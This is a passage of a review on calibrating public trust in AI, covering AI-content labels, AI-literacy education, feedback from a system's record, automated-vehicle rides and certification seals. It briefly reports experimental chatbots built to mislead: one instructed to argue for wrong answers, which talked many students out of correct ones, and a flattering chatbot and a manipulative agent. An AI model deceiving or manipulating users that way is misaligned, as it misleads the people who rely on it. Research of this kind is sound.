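A label can show that AI made a news story or picture without showing whether it is true, but readers don't always separate the two. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that 4,976 people in the US and UK did not equate "AI-generated" with "false". But they rated labelled headlines as less accurate, partly because they assumed AI had done all the work. This happened whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them.

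*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) repeated the test in mid-2024 with a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who represent the public better than the usual online volunteers. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, and half saw a line at the end attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly lowered interest in the policy, but it did not detectably change support for the policy or concern about misinformation online. The drop in perceived accuracy was much smaller among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI.

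People can rely on the AI label on a picture instead of judging the claim that comes with it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the US and EU 24 social media posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and the last saw posts of which a third were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But the groups that saw labels believed fewer true claims with AI images, and more false claims with real photographs, than the group that saw none.

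The researchers measured discrimination with a score called d′, which serves the same purpose as the gap between accepting right and wrong advice:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who believes 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones scores about 0.48, and one who believes 40% and 25% scores about 0.42. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Labels made people very slightly worse at telling true from false, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

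People still relied on the labels when some were wrong, although most said users would lose trust in labelling if they noticed such mistakes. In the group with correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without a label, though there were none. Even so, about three-quarters of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

Labelling some AI-generated images can also make unlabelled images look more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of which had AI-generated or AI-altered images. In the two groups that saw labels, three of those six were labelled. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same side effect in two larger experiments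 with 11,044 people in all, and also found that labels lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible.

### When lower trust is the right response

A fall in trust after disclosure hurts the person or company that discloses, but it may make other people's trust more accurate. Researchers often treat it as a drawback of transparency. If 10% of a newspaper's human-written articles contain a serious error and 20% of its AI-written ones do, a reader who learns that AI wrote an article is right to trust it less, even if that article has no errors. Her lower trust would be a bias if both error rates were 10%, but an experimenter who added the label to an identical text would record it as a bias in either case.

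The experiments on labelled news cannot show which of these cases applies, because they hold the content constant and do not measure how often real AI articles are wrong. Altay and Gilardi's finding suggests that part of the fall is a mistake, since people assumed the articles were fully automated when AI may have done very little. Fuller disclosure may not correct this, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people learned that AI had only done the proofreading.

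It is harder to judge whether the students who trusted their professor less were right to do so. If AI marks essays as accurately as she does, they lost trust in grades that deserved it. But they may also have expected her to read their work, and they learned from the disclosure that she had not read it as carefully as they had assumed. They should then trust her commitment less, even if the grades are perfect.

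Lower trust was the right response to the flattering chatbot and the manipulative agent, because the researchers had built both to be untrustworthy. By the standard of calibrated trust, the disclosures about the agent succeeded, while the banners on the chatbot lowered trust only a little. A company that judged its warnings by whether they raised trust would have rejected both. Another sign of success is that readers in Prajod's experiment checked sources more often after either form of disclosure, including the single line that did not lower their trust.

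A justified fall in trust can still do harm if people transfer that trust to those who disclose nothing. The designer who admits to using AI loses clients' trust to a competitor who hides it, and a labelled fake makes an unlabelled one look more real. If Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures applied to fakes on a real platform, five unlabelled fakes would together gain about as much credibility as one labelled fake lost. The effect on unlabelled images may well be weaker when labels are rare, but we can't tell from the experiment, because both label groups saw the same number of labels.

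## Public information and AI literacy

A notice about AI reaches people who are already reading the article or talking to the chatbot. Advocates of public education want to reach them earlier, through school lessons, news and campaigns. They aim to raise AI literacy, which is broader than skill with one particular system and covers what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail. Advocates who expect it to build trust assume that people distrust what they do not understand. Scientists made the same assumption about their own work long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested it for decades.

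### The deficit model

In the 1980s scientists and governments feared that people in Europe and North America were turning against science and might stop funding it. In Britain, a report by the geneticist Walter Bodmer led the Royal Society and two other bodies to set up a committee on the public understanding of science in 1985. Surveys from those years found that most people knew little of what school textbooks teach. Many scientists concluded that ignorance and fear caused public resistance to nuclear power or genetic engineering, and the resistance would shrink if people learned the facts. Critics called this the "deficit model" because it blames the resistance on a lack of knowledge.

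Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested the link between knowledge of science and attitudes towards it, using data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries. The surveys included short quizzes, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Within each survey, the researchers compared people of the same age, sex and education. Across all the surveys, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz were on average only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable towards science.

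The link between knowledge and attitudes depended on the subject. It was 0.14 for science in general, about zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to genetically modified food better than general scientific knowledge did. Allum and colleagues write that the link between biology knowledge and these attitudes was about as strong as the link for science in general, but their coefficients add up to only 0.07, about half as much.

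None of this research was about AI, and the researchers deliberately made no claim about what caused the link, since people who like science may learn more of it. If AI resembles genetically modified food in this respect, teaching general science will improve people's opinion of AI very little, and teaching them about AI itself will improve it slightly more.

The small positive link has held up well. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analysed a 2018 survey of 149,014 people and found that those who knew more about science were more positive about it in 143 of 144 countries, with Morocco the exception. The link was 0.16 after adjustment for income, schooling and other factors. However, their literacy score was crude. It used three questions, including whether people had ever heard of a vaccine and how well they had understood a definition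 they had just been given. The question about the definition measures how informed people feel.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Surveys that link knowledge of AI with trust often ask people to rate their own knowledge. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 1,040 people in the UK and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 and how far they agreed with the statement "I know how AI technology can help me". Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government, scientists and other people, each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.23 points more trust in AI in the UK and 0.14 in Japan.

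Agreeing with the statement may reflect enthusiasm for AI as much as knowledge of it, because the statement assumes that AI can help. The result therefore supports public education less clearly than it appears to. When the researchers also controlled for people's fear of AI and optimism about its benefits, the link fell to 0.07 in Japan and disappeared in the UK. In both countries, people with a university degree trusted AI slightly less than otherwise similar people without one, by about 0.2 points.

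Such surveys provide more evidence about fear than most studies of trust do. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, a survey of 1,482 students, higher AI literacy scores were associated with better attitudes to AI (r = 0.285) and less anxiety about it (r = −0.434). The link with anxiety is fairly strong, but anxious students may avoid AI and so learn less about it.

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed without knowing how it produces its answers, so a knowledge test can give a different result from a self-rating. The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study in which people with more general digital literacy trusted medical AI more, while those with more AI literacy trusted it less because they were more aware of the risks. The reviewers conclude that literacy recalibrates trust more than it raises it.

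### Why people who know less may be keener on AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave people multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions about AI and measured their receptivity, meaning how inclined they were to use it. Receptivity differs from trust, although two of the seven studies included a question about trust in companies that use AI.

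Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In one study, 64% of 301 online participants predicted this, and 17% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company for the same study said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

In these studies, people with lower scores on the AI literacy test were more open to using AI. Among 234 American undergraduates, lower scorers were more willing to let a chatbot help with their essays. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, lower scorers had a stronger preference for AI over a human in tasks such as thinking up a funny story or planning a date. The correlation was about −0.32, calculated from the reported statistics. The link was much weaker for general opinions about AI products, with a correlation of about −0.07 among 1,000 people.

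Tully and colleagues explain the finding by comparing AI to a magic trick. A person who knows little about AI may think a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, so a program that can do it may seem magical. The awe she feels makes her want to use it. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in data is less impressed. Participants with lower scores saw AI as more magical and reported more awe, and these responses statistically accounted for part of the link between scores and receptivity.

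The last study tested the idea more directly by varying the tasks its 1,006 participants judged. Some judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and in this group people with lower AI literacy were again keener on AI. The others judged tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources, and in this group people with higher literacy were keener. People one standard deviation above average in literacy rated AI about 1.7 points higher on a seven-point scale for the second kind of task than for the first, compared with 0.6 points higher for people one standard deviation below average. People with higher literacy therefore distinguished much more sharply between tasks, which is what Lee and See called specificity.

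People with lower literacy were more receptive to AI, even though they were also more afraid of its effects on humanity and thought it less capable. If teaching produced the same pattern, a course could lower both perceived risk and enthusiasm for AI, whereas the usual recommendation assumes that fear and reluctance fall together. Tully and colleagues warn policymakers that educating the public may reduce AI's appeal.

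That warning goes beyond their evidence, because they measured literacy but did not try to raise it. They say that raising literacy in a short experiment is difficult, and call for studies that do it. One of the seven studies compared 27 countries on an index of AI talent, which counts things like AI job titles and programming activity. This index doesn't measure what ordinary people know, since a country can have many AI engineers and a poorly informed public.

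In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. He reproduced the overall link between lower literacy and greater AI use, but it came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. For each standard deviation of extra literacy, the odds of having used such a tool fell by about a third. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was small and not statistically significant, though it became significant with the original study's adjustments. He concludes that people with lower literacy had tried a wider range of AI products, which doesn't show that they were more receptive to AI in general.

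Careless answering could explain some of the link between low test scores and reported use of AI tools. Between 65% and 78% of respondents had never used each of the less familiar tools, so anyone who answered at random would have scored badly on the test and also reported using several of them. Tully and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks in most of their studies, but some of these checks were single sums such as 12 − 4 at the start of a survey. The link also appeared among 1,099 people in a study with stricter checks at the end, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it.

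*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* describes a different pattern, in which novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy trust it most accurately, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. Both accounts may be right, since the review is partly about familiarity, while Tully and colleagues tested knowledge. People can be very familiar with chatbots without knowing how they work.

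### What people think after reading about AI

Experiments can separate the effect of information from differences between people who seek it out and people who don't. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 US adults to read three paragraphs about advances in AI or three about other scientific advances. After each paragraph, participants rated how much they trusted the advance on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their understanding, fear, excitement and belief that it could benefit humanity.

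| Field | AI paragraph | Other paragraph | Difference in trust (standard deviations) | Share of the difference that went through felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 | 7% |
| Medicine | A program that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 | 1% |
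| Personal relationships | Romance with chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of love | −1.22 | 10% |

People trusted the AI advances less in every field, and least of all in personal relationships. The gap was smallest in medicine, although mistakes there do the most harm. If people distrusted AI because they did not understand it, as the deficit model holds, felt understanding should have accounted for much of the gap, but it accounted for very little (last column). Excitement accounted for more of it in medicine, fear in linguistics, and perceived benefit to humanity in relationships. These shares come from a mediation analysis with the same weakness as the one by Truss and colleagues, in which participants rated their understanding and their trust at the same time.

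The paragraphs also differed in ways other than the presence of AI. Readers don't have to act on a finding about babies, but many people find a chatbot that offers romance disturbing. Some of the gap in trust may therefore reflect what this particular chatbot does.

Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment cannot show whether information about AI raises or lowers trust, because everyone read something and nobody rated their trust in AI beforehand. The AI paragraphs may have raised trust by less than the other paragraphs did, lowered it, or left it unchanged and only reminded people of what they already thought.

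In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of two short texts or nothing. The favourable text described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the unfavourable one described how much electricity AI consumes. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by about 21 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by about 29.

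The unfavourable text also affected opinions on matters it didn't discuss. People who read it expected AI to be worse for humanity (by 10.5 points), intended to use it less (by 9.3 points), and were somewhat more likely to support environmental regulation of AI companies. The favourable text changed neither expectations about AI's effect on humanity nor intended use. Bad news about AI may affect a wider range of opinions than good news does, but the researchers point out that the favourable text was about buildings and the unfavourable one about AI in general, so readers had more reason to generalise from the unfavourable one. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

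All the texts lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI and the environment, by between 3.7 and 5.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale where the average was about 49. The researchers suggest that many people hadn't previously considered AI's energy use and its energy savings together. A campaign that teaches people something can therefore lower the self-ratings that many surveys use to measure literacy.

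Brodeur and colleagues measured beliefs, not trust, and only just after people had read the text. Still, their experiment shows that whether information makes opinions of AI more or less favorable depends on its content. Informing the public will therefore not necessarily raise trust, because accurate information about AI includes its failures and drawbacks.

Information can also correct exaggerated suspicion. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the short introduction to generative AI did this for readers of labelled articles.

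### Lessons and exercises

Few randomised tests of AI courses measure trust. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise with 274 adults in the United States. Half of them played a language model going through its training, and the control group did a different activity. Those who played the model then reported higher AI literacy, with an average score of 55.2 against 51.4 in the control group (d of about 0.58).

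Trust in AI fell in both groups. The researchers suggest this happened because both activities discussed AI's limitations. If so, the extra literacy from the role-play contributed little to the drop. But the experiment had no group that did neither activity, so people may have just given lower ratings the second time they answered. Literacy was also self-reported, so it is unclear how much participants learned.

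Such teaching might change more than trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, shows people cards about the risks of language models and, in some groups, the mechanisms behind them. It measures general trust in the models, trust in them compared with ordinary web search, and people's confidence that they can judge when to rely on them. Separate measures are useful because a good lesson could lower general trust and raise this confidence. However, the confidence is self-rated, so it doesn't show whether people's judgement has improved.

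*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a university course built on that idea. Partway through, students encounter consequential AI failures. The teacher reports that they became frustrated and began to question answers they had previously accepted. By the end, they accepted AI's suggestions on subjects they knew well and checked or overruled them when more was at stake. This is close to ideal calibrated trust, but the evidence is a teacher's informal observations of their own students, as the paper acknowledges. The students might also have learned the same lesson from using AI for a term without the course.

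According to the paper, a proper trial would randomly assign students to this course, ordinary lessons about AI or no lessons, and later record how they actually used AI. The delay matters because similar teaching that prepares people to resist misinformation weakens after about 13 days unless it is repeated. No trial of AI lessons seems to have tracked trust or perceived risk for months.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* summarises a panel study that comes closest to a long follow-up. Researchers interviewed the same people in the United States, Spain and Chile twice. AI literacy had no direct effect on trust in AI-generated news, but it was linked to trust indirectly, through people's attitudes to AI. The repeat interviews make it easier to see which of these came first, but the researchers didn't assign literacy at random.

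### Whether education polarises

Education might widen the gap in trust between supporters and sceptics without changing the average. Suppose half the people in a course start with a trust rating of 5 out of 7 and half with 3. If the lessons move the first half to 5.5 and the second half to 2.5, the average stays at 4. A researcher who compared only averages would report that the course had no effect, even though the gap between the two halves had grown from 2 points to 3.

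Studies of other technologies give some reason to expect this. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative attitudes to agricultural biotechnology. They also cite work showing that people who know more about science have more consistent opinions about it. Sturgis and colleagues describe studies in which people who knew more were more supportive of a technology overall, but among conservatives or religious people, those who knew more were no more supportive, or even less so. Nikolova and Angrisani cite a 2017 paper by Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff that found that people with more education and science literacy hold more polarised beliefs on controversial scientific topics.

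Almost all of these findings are correlations. People who already feel strongly about genetically modified crops have more reason to read about them, so strong opinions may lead to knowledge as well as result from it. Most of the studies also concern subjects that had already divided the public along political or religious lines.

There is little direct evidence about AI. Nikolova and Angrisani found that the gap in trust between AI and other science was about the same regardless of how much people said they already knew. This is weak evidence against the idea that better-informed people react more strongly, but about three-quarters of the AI readers put themselves in the bottom two of five awareness levels, leaving few well-informed people to compare. The researchers also did not ask whether people supported or opposed AI before reading, which a test of polarisation would require.

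In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, people on the right in the UK trusted AI more than people on the left, by about 0.07 points for each step on an 11-point political scale, after adjustment for their other attitudes. In Japan, political position made no difference. An information campaign is therefore more likely to divide people by politics in the UK than in Japan. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to run a randomised trial and record participants' politics and trust in AI beforehand.

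## Training and direct experience with a particular system

Lessons about AI in general cover systems that range from excellent to useless, but people who use one program every day can learn how good it is, as long as they find out when it was wrong. Its developers can speed this up with practice cases or a short lesson. Makers of robots and self-driving cars can let people meet the robot or ride in the car.

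### How people learn from a system's record

People who learn from experience start with an expectation, see an outcome and revise the expectation. Psychologists often describe the revision with a simple rule:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (outcome − old expectation)

Suppose each result moves a person's expectation of a system part of the way toward 100% after a success or toward 0% after a failure, and further for people who react more strongly. If a woman expects a translation program to be right 80% of the time and moves a fifth of the way, a right translation raises her expectation to 84% and a wrong one lowers it to 64%. The error moves her four times as far because it surprised her more. Trust can therefore fall faster than it grows even in someone who treats successes and failures alike.

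Trust in the delivery robot from the earlier experiment on apologies fits this pattern. Average trust rose about a third of the way to 100 after the robot succeeded, then fell about a quarter of the way to zero after it failed. The fall was much bigger in points, but no bigger than the rule predicts. The comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't a probability of success.

The rule works only if the woman can find out whether a translation was right. If she can't read the language she is translating into, her expectation stays at 80% however bad the program is. The rule also produces a single figure for the whole program, which may be good at menus and bad at contracts. To get what Lee and See called specificity, she has to keep a separate record for each kind of text.

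### When people see the outcomes

None of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined randomised outcome feedback, but *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) did, in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then went through the same couples again, saw the predictions of a model that was about 79% accurate, and revised their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Independently of the charts, half the groups learned the real outcome after each couple.

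The researchers call their outcome behavioural trust, but they measured reliance, using the weight of advice. Feedback raised reliance by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The charts raised it by 0.15 at most, and that gain depended on details of the analysis.

Feedback improved the predictions much less than it increased reliance. Errors shrank by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the change could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because participants with feedback more often overshot or contradicted the model's advice. Overshooting, such as going from 50% to 90% after seeing the model's 70%, rose from 8.5% of cases to 21.3%. Contradicting, such as dropping from 50% to 40% after seeing the same advice, rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Participants may have noticed that every couple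 either wanted a second date or didn't, and so moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%.

When following the model made a prediction worse, people who received feedback relied on it less for the next couple of predictions, and their next prediction tended to be worse too. The model was right about four times in five, so a single error was weak evidence against it.

The model was better at the task than the participants, so relying on it more was usually sensible. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used a bad adviser, which is needed to test whether feedback also teaches people to abandon one. In its third experiment, students discussed four questions, mostly on physics and probability, with a chatbot instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly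 and with great confidence (95% on average), the chatbot argued for the wrong answer regardless of which side it had argued before. The table shows how many students it talked out of the right answer.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to these four groups and to four others that read a one-line recommendation instead of holding a conversation. Without feedback, the gap between the good and the bad chatbot favored the bad one, but it could be due to chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people who received AI recommendations without feedback showed no learning overall.

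The students with feedback learned how often the chatbot had been right, but not how to judge its current argument. After four good answers from the chatbot, two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer they were almost sure of, a far higher share than among students without feedback. A good record therefore makes people easier to mislead if the system later gets worse, for example after an update or on an unfamiliar subject.

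Students relied on the chatbot from the start and became more careful only after they saw it fail. In the first experiment, where everyone had feedback, the always-wrong chatbot prevailed in 56% of its disagreements with students in the first round and 35% in the fourth. It still persuaded 61% of students on a last question that they were unsure about. They had noticed that it was often wrong, but they thought honest error was about as likely as an instruction to mislead (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they learned about the chatbot's ability but almost nothing about its integrity.

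### Tutorials and short lessons

Users often can't get feedback, so researchers have tried to prepare them in advance. Early results were mixed. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials for spotting fake reviews. Guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly raise trust in its predictions, and one participant could not understand why the model had picked out particular words. In a 2021 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, a short written warning that a model does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They then studied lessons for the general public in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

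*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested 249 people to see whether a tutorial on how AI advice can fail would help them use it. The tutorial made no difference to reliance or performance overall. People who had overrated their own performance on the first set of tasks then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, while people who had underrated theirs did worse. The tutorial may have convinced the second group that they could do without the AI. But the same pattern can appear without any tutorial, because many people who underrate their score had a lucky first set and are unlikely to be as lucky again. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people practised finding an AI's weaknesses, but this did not make their reliance match the AI's quality either.

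A recent trial with a chatbot had a worse result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. First, 19 of the pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a short general introduction.

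| | Introduction only | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Gap | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The lesson made pupils warier of ChatGPT but no better at catching its errors. They accepted fewer of its right answers, a statistically significant drop, and fewer of its wrong answers, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Pupils who had read the lesson still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. Across both groups, pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which suggests they spent the extra time doubting ChatGPT more than solving the puzzle.

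The study had so few pupils that the result needs repeating, and two other studies suggest the opposite. Puppart and Aru describe a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a brief lesson for middle-school pupils improved their judgement of a chatbot's answers in a science task and raised their scores modestly. How long that benefit lasts is unknown. Pupils may do better with a lesson tied to the subject they are working on, since a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help them find the mistake in its answer to a puzzle.

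### Telling people to stay sceptical

Training can be as little as a single instruction to be careful. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports a test of such an instruction with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. They sorted either pictures into real and AI-generated or abstract shapes into two types, first alone and then in a second session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice, which was about 90% at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

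Everyone read that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. Half also read that its errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting them, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The researchers measured accuracy with d′, as in the experiment on labelled images. The AI's advice improved the cautioned group's score by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the gap is tiny, the intervals overlap, and in one of the four versions of the experiment the instruction seemed to help.

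Cautioned participants gained about 0.13 less than the others from right advice, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The Estonian lesson likewise led people to miss some good advice and gave them little or no protection from bad advice. Participants received the instruction only once. The paper describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce overreliance.

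The results show that trust fell and distrust rose as the advice got worse, although the abstract mistakenly reports the reverse. Participants did not react when accuracy dropped from 90% to 75%, only when it dropped further. They seem to have noticed the decline without being given the right answers, probably because they had practised the task and could recognise some of the errors. Once the advice was good again, they performed as well with it as before, but their trust ratings had not recovered.

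### Rides in automated vehicles and meetings with robots

People in a car or beside a robot usually see the outcome at once, but their prior expectations still affect how they react to it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which information that made automated vehicles seem risky lowered trust compared with a control group that received no information, while information that made them seem safe raised it.

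Participants then judged automated driving with and without errors. When the vehicle made errors, perceived risk rose much more sharply in the control group than among people who had read about the risks. The learning rule predicts this, because errors surprise people less if they already expect them. Another possible explanation is that people who had read about the risks already gave high ratings, which had less room to rise. If the learning rule explains the result, a manufacturer that is open about failures loses some trust at the start but keeps more of it after the first mistake.

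In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), about 30 people filled in questionnaires before and after two automated drives. Among the 28 who answered both times, general readiness to trust automation rose from 3.24 to 3.37, a change that could easily be due to chance. After the drives, participants rated their trust in the system itself at 3.73, which suggests mild agreement that they trusted it. There is no earlier rating for comparison, and people can hardly rate a system they haven't used. The drives may therefore have taught them a good deal about this vehicle without changing their view of automation in general.

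Even a clear rise in trust would not show that the ride caused it, because people may have relaxed by the second questionnaire or feel obliged to answer favourably. A trial would need a control group that rides with a human driver or doesn't ride at all, and a third questionnaire some weeks later.

### Trust that grows because nothing went wrong

Most rides are uneventful, and each uneventful ride raises trust. Suppose one car makes a frightening mistake on one ride in 1,000 and another on one ride in 100. The chance of taking ten rides without seeing a mistake is:

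- safer car: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%
- more dangerous car: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Nine out of ten passengers in the more dangerous car therefore have the same experience as nearly everyone in the safer one. If a passenger starts out expecting a 50% chance of a good ride and her a is 0.2, ten good rides raise her expectation to about 95% in either car. She trusts the car more, but she still can't tell which one she is in. She would need about 300 rides without a mistake to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100. To learn about rare and serious failures, passengers have to rely on someone who has counted far more rides than they will ever take.

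The same applies to a robot that hands over parts or guides visitors. Ten smooth handovers are good evidence that it doesn't fail half the time, but very little evidence of how it behaves when a child runs in front of it, because that hasn't happened yet.

### Who volunteers

People who sign up for a ride in a self-driving car probably already trust such cars more than people who don't. Suppose volunteers rate their trust at 5 out of 7 before the ride, everyone else rates theirs at 3, and the ride adds 0.2. A survey comparing riders with non-riders would find a gap of 2.2 points, of which the ride caused less than a tenth. Randomly choosing which volunteers get a ride would give the correct effect for volunteers, but the effect may differ for the people a public campaign most wants to reach. They start with lower expectations, so a good ride might raise their trust more, or the ride might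 frighten them.

Follow-up surveys have a similar problem when frightened people don't come back. If eight of ten riders rate their trust at 5 and the other two rate it at 2, the average is 4.4. If those two skip the next survey, the average rises to 5, although nobody has changed their mind.

Self-selection also affects the trials of lessons. Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools. Ten took part, and only 42 pupils finished the questionnaire. Pupils who choose to do maths puzzles for a chance at a book token may be more willing than most to check ChatGPT's answers, and better at it.

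## Certificates, seals and trust labels

Passengers can't take enough rides to learn how often a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake, so someone else has to count the mistakes and report the result. A certification label is a short way to report it. An outside body checks a system, or the company behind it, against a written standard, and the company may then display a seal. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that users often cannot verify the quality of an AI system before or after using it.

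*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the Digital Trust Label, a working example from Switzerland. A company applies voluntarily, and auditors check its product against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A separate committee double-checks their report. The company has to fix any faults before it gets the label. Certification lasts three years, with two audits during that time.

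A seal can lead to well-placed trust only if people notice it, understand what it covers and believe the organisation that issued it, and only if the system deserves it. Suppose a seal would raise trust by one point among people who notice, understand and believe it. If 60% of users notice it, 70% of those understand it and 70% of those believe the issuer, the average user's trust rises by much less:

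1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29 points

### Experiments in which a seal raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison) and rated how far they would trust the AI, from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label and rated the same systems again, imagining that the systems carried the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems also rose.

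The survey had no control group. Between the two ratings, participants had to say whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

The label may have worked about equally well at high and low stakes, although Scharowski and colleagues conclude that it did more at high stakes. Trust rose by 9.1 points at high stakes and 6.6 at low stakes, but trust in the low-stakes uses started higher and had less room to rise. The label closed about 18% of the gap between starting trust and 100 at high stakes, and about 20% at low stakes.

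De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Beyond Black Boxes*, with three experiments that randomised whether people saw a label. Most participants imagined applying for a job with a company that uses a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. They rated MyJob's competence, goodwill and integrity, and their willingness to use such systems, on seven-point scales. In the third experiment, half the participants judged a music recommender instead. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among people who saw a label.

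| Experiment | Label | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Seal alone | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 (232 people) | Seal alone | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 (232 people) | Seal listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 (846 people), music recommender | Seal listing seven requirements | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

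The label helped every time, but by very different amounts. The plain seal raised MyJob's perceived competence more than twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, even though both experiments used the same scenario and recruited participants through social media and direct messages. The third experiment is the best guide because its participants resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Its effect on perceived competence was about d = 0.6 (calculated from the reported statistics), larger than most effects of explanations on trust.

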